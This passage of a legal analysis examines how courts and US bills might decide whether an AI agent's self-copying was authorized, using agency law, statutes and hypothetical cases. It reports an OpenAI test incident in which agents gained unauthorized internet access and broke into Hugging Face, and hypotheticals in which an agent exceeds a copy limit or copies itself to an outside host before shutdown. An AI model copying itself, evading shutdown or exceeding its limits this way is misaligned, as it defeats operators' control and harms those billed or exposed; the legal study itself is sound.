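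Liability for negligence would depend on whether the shop or the developer took reasonable care. That standard suits the OpenAI incident quite well. Some of the company's staff had noticed the agents' message board and unauthorized internet access in late May. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198.

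Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. Published accounts of past incidents make that more likely, because a developer who has read them will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to get around its restrictions.

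Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if some risk to outsiders remains however careful everyone is. A shop could cap the number of copies in its cloud settings, limit its payment card and check the logs every day, and an agent might still get a copy out. Negligence law could then leave people injured by the copy without compensation. The law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable solution for advanced AI. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no usable record of what happened.

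The paper otherwise proposes keeping liability based on fault and making the developer's duties more specific. An agent would have to describe any irreversible, costly or legally significant step and get confirmation before taking it. Copying itself to an outside host would presumably count as such a step. A user who knowingly turned confirmations off might bear more of the loss. The developer or deployer would also have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a court could hold missing records against whichever company controlled the logging.

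No court has tested this proposal, and the paper acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving whatever an agent asks. Shop staff who click "yes" to forty routine requests a day may well do the same when the agent asks to start a copy on someone else's server.

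## How a court could decide whether a copy was approved

As of December 2026, no enacted statute appears to forbid an AI system from copying itself without human approval, and no published court decision seems to classify such copying under agency law. Courts may soon have to address the question, because several bills before the US Congress depend on the word "authorization" but do not define it.

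### What enacted laws cover

The closest American statutes are California's SB 53, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Neither law mentions an AI system copying itself.

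The two laws now share most of their definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model can create such a risk by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Unauthorized exfiltration of a model's weights, meaning their removal from the systems where they belong, is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the agent in Case 4 had moved a frontier model's weights to the outside host and the copy had hurt nobody, the move would not meet that definition.

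The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill, explains that the sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The original version, quoted in Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, which an amendment removed, a court might have had to decide whether a request to keep a website running included a request for extra copies.

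Both laws mainly require disclosure, but they could indirectly create an approval rule. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework never to let a model copy itself without staff approval, that promise would be enforceable, and a judge would have to work out what the company meant by "approval". In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These duties don't apply to the lighting shop, because it doesn't train models.

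The preamble to the European Union's 2024 AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention, but the Act does not ban such copying.

### What the bills in Congress would add

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, 2026, would give developers of the models it covers seven days to report behavior suggesting that a model was "autonomously attempting to exfiltrate model weights without authorization" outside a testing environment. This would apply even if the attempt failed and nobody was hurt. The bill would probably not cover the simplest kind of copying, starting another session with a hosted model, because that moves no weights.

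Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses much of California's wording but drops the requirement of death or injury for both unauthorized exfiltration and loss of control. Under its definition, moving the weights in Case 4 could be a critical safety incident as soon as it happened, if the model was large enough.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closer to identifying who must give permission. Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to report any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is a system gaining access to its own weights without the authorization of the "developer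 or operator, as the case may be". The bill does not specify what happens if one of them agrees and the other refuses. It's also unclear whether the example would cover an agent that copied its weights to keep a website running, a goal its operator did intend.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the language of agency law. Its definition of loss of control separately lists a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" and one that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The first description fits Case 3. The second might reach Case 2, because it depends on what people intended rather than what they told the system. Under agency law, though, a wish the shop's owner never expressed would not limit anyone's authority. The bill mentions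 self-replication only as a subject for a government report.

None of these four bills would ban unapproved copying, although a developer deciding whether to report an incident would have to determine whether the copying was authorized. The proposed bans have other targets. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers a proposal to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and the sponsors' summary of it does not mention copying. The Office of Rep. Brad Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a bill to fund research on preventing self-replication, among other risks.

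### From an undefined word to agency law

Suppose Congress banned unauthorized self-copying but didn't define "unauthorized". When Congress uses a term that has a settled meaning in the common law (the law judges develop through their decisions), federal courts presume that Congress intends to keep that meaning. Two Supreme Court cases show how this presumption can lead courts to agency law.

In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a Washington organization that helped homeless people had hired a sculptor, James Earl Reid, to make a statue of a homeless family. Both later claimed the copyright. The organization would have owned it if Reid had been an "employee" acting within the scope of his employment, but the Copyright Act did not define those words. The Supreme Court interpreted them using the general common law of agency. It looked at facts such as who supplied the tools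 and who controlled the working hours, and concluded that Reid was an independent contractor.

*Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) concerned an insurance agent who claimed retirement benefits under a federal law protecting employees. The law defined an employee as "any individual employed by an employer", which the Supreme Court found circular. The Court rejected a test that a lower court had designed to serve the law's purposes, and used the common-law test instead. It contrasted this law with the federal minimum wage law, which defines "employ" to include "suffer or permit to work" and so covers more people than agency law would.

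A court could reasonably treat "authorized" the same way. Authority is central to agency law, and the Supreme Court has used agency law to decide whether the Solicitor General's late approval could validate the Federal Election Commission's petition. But "authorized" is also an ordinary English word, and courts interpreting the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, have disagreed about how much agency law should shape its meaning.

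The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits certain access to computers "without authorization" but does not define the phrase. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a federal appeals court used agency law to interpret it. An employee who planned to start his own business had permanently erased files from his employer's laptop. The court held that his disloyalty had ended his agency relationship, and with it his authority to use the laptop. Three years later, in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, another appeals court rejected this approach. It gave "authorization" its ordinary meaning of permission and held that an employee keeps that permission until the employer withdraws it, even if he uses the computer disloyally.

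*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made the agency reading less likely, at least for computer access. A police sergeant used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he did not exceed his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain that information for other purposes. It left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a written policy. A court that applied a purely technical test to copying would treat every copy an agent's login allowed as authorized, including the four in Case 3. That would make an approval rule nearly useless. The hacking statute is also a poor model here because it concerns entering a computer, not what an agent may do for its principal.

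The presumption is less likely to apply to "approved," which has no comparable technical meaning and suggests that somebody considered the matter and agreed. A shop relying on implied authority would therefore have less support under a statute that required "approval" than under one that prohibited "unauthorized" copies.

Either word also raises the problem that a court could apply the categories of authority to software only by analogy. An analogy has less force than the presumption the Supreme Court used for "employee" in *Reid* and *Darden*, which concerned people to whom agency law already applied.

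The presumption also does not apply if a statute indicates a different meaning. The purpose of an approval rule is to have a person decide before a copy starts running. That is a good reason to exclude apparent authority and ratification, but a weaker reason to exclude implied authority, because implied authority depends on something the principal communicated in advance.

### What "explicit" would change

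The Beijing statement requires "explicit" approval, which probably excludes implied authority, because explicit approval is stated openly rather than left for others to infer. The staff in Case 2 asked the agent to keep the website running and never mentioned copies, so they did not explicitly approve any, however sensible the copies were.

Legislatures already restrict implied authority for some serious acts. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many US states have adopted, an agent may make gifts or delegate its authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. General permission to manage someone's affairs isn't enough. If a court read "explicit" the same way, a general instruction to manage a website would not cover self-copying.

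The staff can explicitly approve a class of copies without approving each one separately, for example by writing "start up to two copies of yourself when the site is busy". "Run another instance of yourself" is just as clear, even though it doesn't use the word "copy". "Scale up as needed" is more doubtful, because engineers commonly use the phrase for adding servers, and a reader has to infer that it includes more AI agents.

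Staff who turn on a setting that automatically approves every command have probably not explicitly approved copying, because they may have only wanted to avoid interruptions. This could change if the setting's description warned that it would let the agent make copies and the staff had to acknowledge the warning.

A strict reading of "explicit" would also affect all four copies in Case 3. The limit of two suggests that the staff would tolerate the first two, but it doesn't openly approve them. A court might hesitate to penalize the shop for copies within its own limit. The staff could avoid the problem by writing "you may run up to two copies".

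### An order of questions for a judge

A judge would first need to confirm that the system made a "copy" as the statute defines it. The following five questions could then decide whether anyone had approved it:

1. Whose approval does the statute require? If it names the operator, the shop's permission counts and the developer's does not. If it names nobody, the business that deployed the agent is the most natural choice, because it gives the instructions. The judge must also check that the employee who approved the copy had the power to do so for the shop.
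2. What had that person or business communicated before the copy started? The judge should collect the system prompt, later messages, permission settings and any record of past dealings, and work out which of them reached the agent. Instructions that a stranger planted on a web page do not count.
3. Would a reasonable person with those instructions have believed that the copy was wanted? This is where implied authority matters. If the statute requires explicit approval, the judge should instead ask whether the instructions openly covered the copy.
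4. Did the copy break a limit? A specific prohibition overrides anything a reasonable person might infer from a general goal. A limit on the number of copies should apply to the original and all its descendants together.
5. What did the shop do afterwards? Its reaction may help to show what an unclear instruction meant, and it can affect the penalty. It should not turn an unapproved copy into an approved one unless the statute accepts later approval.

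Taking the questions in this order prevents a court from judging permission with hindsight. A judge who began with how the copy behaved would be more likely to see a harmless copy as approved and a destructive one as unapproved, even if the agents that made them had identical instructions. The order also keeps the question of who pays the cloud host out of the decision.

A court could probably decide Case 2 on the third question alone, because the shop had set a goal but no limit. The staff's reaction to the bill would be useful only if the instruction's meaning was still in doubt.

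### Who has to prove approval

In an ordinary contract dispute, the person who relies on an agent's authority usually has to prove it. A wholesaler suing the lighting shop, for example, would have to show that the manager had authority to order the bulbs. Under an approval rule, the shop would want to prove authority and the government would want to disprove it.

The burden of proof would depend on how the legislature wrote the rule. If the absence of approval is part of the violation, the government normally has to prove that nobody approved the copy. If the statute bans all self-copying but exempts approved copies, the business claiming the exemption usually has to prove that someone approved the copy. A sentence such as "no AI system may copy itself without human approval" could be read either way.

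A civil statute could reasonably place the burden of proving that a copy was approved on the shop, which has the prompts, logs and staff messages. Otherwise, a regulator would have to prove that no employee had ever given permission. But if the shop rents a hosted model, the developer may hold some of the logs, and a small business could lose because another company had deleted them. Requiring the developer to keep these logs and share them with the shop would reduce this risk.

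In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors convicted under a federal law against distributing certain drugs "except as authorized". The Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. If a copying statute worked the same way, a shop owner who honestly thought "keep the website running" included extra copies might escape conviction even if the judge read the instruction more narrowly. The Court relied partly on the words "knowingly or intentionally" in the drug law, and a copying statute might not contain them.

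### How strict reading could enlarge "authorized"

American courts also apply the rule of lenity, under which they resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule gives people fair warning of what is criminal. Courts applying it usually read a statute's words narrowly, but in a ban on copying "without authorization" they could read "authorization" broadly, because counting more kinds of permission as authorization makes less copying a crime.

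Lenity would help the shop most in Case 2, where its claim to implied authority is already plausible. In Case 5, the shop's lawyers could argue that "authorized" also includes ratification, but that argument is weaker. Lenity applies only if serious doubt remains after a court has considered the statute's text and purpose, and a requirement to get permission most naturally refers to permission before the act. Lenity would not help the shop with the third and fourth copies in Case 3, since no ordinary meaning of "authorized" includes an act the shop had specifically forbidden.

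Criminal penalties can influence civil cases too. *Brekka* was a lawsuit between a company and its former employee, but the court applied lenity because the same words also defined a crime and should have one meaning in both settings. The four bills with public texts that refer to authorization use fines or civil penalties in their incident provisions. By contrast, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years. If a legislature attached such a sentence to unauthorized copying, courts might allow more copying than they would under a civil rule. Adding the word "explicit" would remove much of the doubt on which lenity depends.

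### The six cases compared

The table gives the likely result of each case. The columns for actual authority, apparent authority and ratification treat the AI agent as if it were a human manager. The column for explicit approval assumes that approval must come from the shop and before the copy starts.

| Case | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Ratification | Explicit prior approval | Instrumentality view |
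|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Told to start two copies | Yes, express | Not needed | Not needed | Approved | The shop's act |
| 2. Starts three copies when traffic rises | Probably implied, if the copies did necessary work | Host can probably collect its bill | Possible if staff knowingly keep them | Not approved | The shop's act |
| 3. Runs four copies despite a limit of two | None for at least two copies | Host can probably collect its bill | None on these facts | Two clearly not approved; the other two doubtful | The shop's act |
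| 4. Copies itself to an outside host before a shutdown | None | Depends on the shop's earlier dealings with the host | Possible if the agent ordered in the shop's name | Not approved | Shop may have to pay; unclear whose tool the copy is |
| 5. Staff leave the Case 3 copies running | None for at least two copies when they started | Adds nothing to Case 3 | Possible if someone in charge knew the material facts | Same as Case 3, because later approval is too late | The shop's act |
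| 6. A copy starts a third copy | Probably none for the third copy | Host can probably collect its bill | Possible if staff knowingly keep it | Third copy not approved | The shop's act |

The choice between actual authority and explicit approval changes the outcome mainly in Case 2. This case is also probably the most common, because businesses often give AI agents goals without listing the permitted means. The instrumentality column shows who is responsible for the copying, not whether anyone approved it.

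### Choices for whoever writes the rule

A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by defining approval in a statute. It could, for example, adopt actual authority alone, so that a copy is approved if, when the copy started, a reasonable person with the system's instructions would have believed that the operator wanted it. This would allow useful copies that nobody had thought to mention, while excluding forbidden ones.

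Under this approach, businesses would benefit from giving vague instructions. A shop that told its agent to "do whatever the website needs" could claim to have approved more copies than a careful shop that set out exactly what its agent could do. Courts would also have to hear evidence about what a reasonable operator would have done in the same situation. A legislature could limit both problems by requiring express authority for more serious copies, such as those that run on an outside host, spend money or can make further copies.

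Another option is for the statute to state that neither appearances nor later approval can make a copy authorized. An agent then couldn't make a copy lawful by deceiving a cloud host, and a business couldn't wait to see how a copy turned out before approving it. The statute should also state that it doesn't affect contracts, so that a host with a valid claim can still collect its bill.

If later approval doesn't count, staff who find a useful copy that nobody approved would already be in breach whatever they did next, so they might prefer to delete it quietly. The bills in Congress contain possible remedies for this. The AI Kill Switch Act would excuse minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, and would take voluntary disclosure into account when setting penalties. The AI Incident Reporting Act would generally prevent anyone from using a developer's report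 as evidence against that developer. A copying statute could similarly reduce the penalty for a business that reported an unapproved copy promptly and decided whether to keep it, without treating the copy as approved from the start.

The last option is for a statute to list the copying it permits. It might allow up to five temporary copies inside the operator's own cloud account, as long as they shut down when the task ends and cannot copy themselves. Businesses could build these limits into their software, and a regulator could check most of them from the logs without deciding what anyone reasonably believed.

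Any fixed list would suit some users badly. Five copies may be plenty for a lighting shop, but Anthropic used 1,000 agents to reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list would also become outdated quickly. SB 53 deals with a similar problem by having a state department recommend updates to its main definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on the recommendations. Letting a regulator change the list directly would be faster, though it would give companies a reason to lobby for exceptions.

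A statutory list may also permit copies that the operator doesn't want. If the shop told its agent to make no copies and the agent made two, both could still fall within the statutory limit. The statute would need to let an operator's prohibition override the list, and a court would then still have to interpret the operator's instructions.
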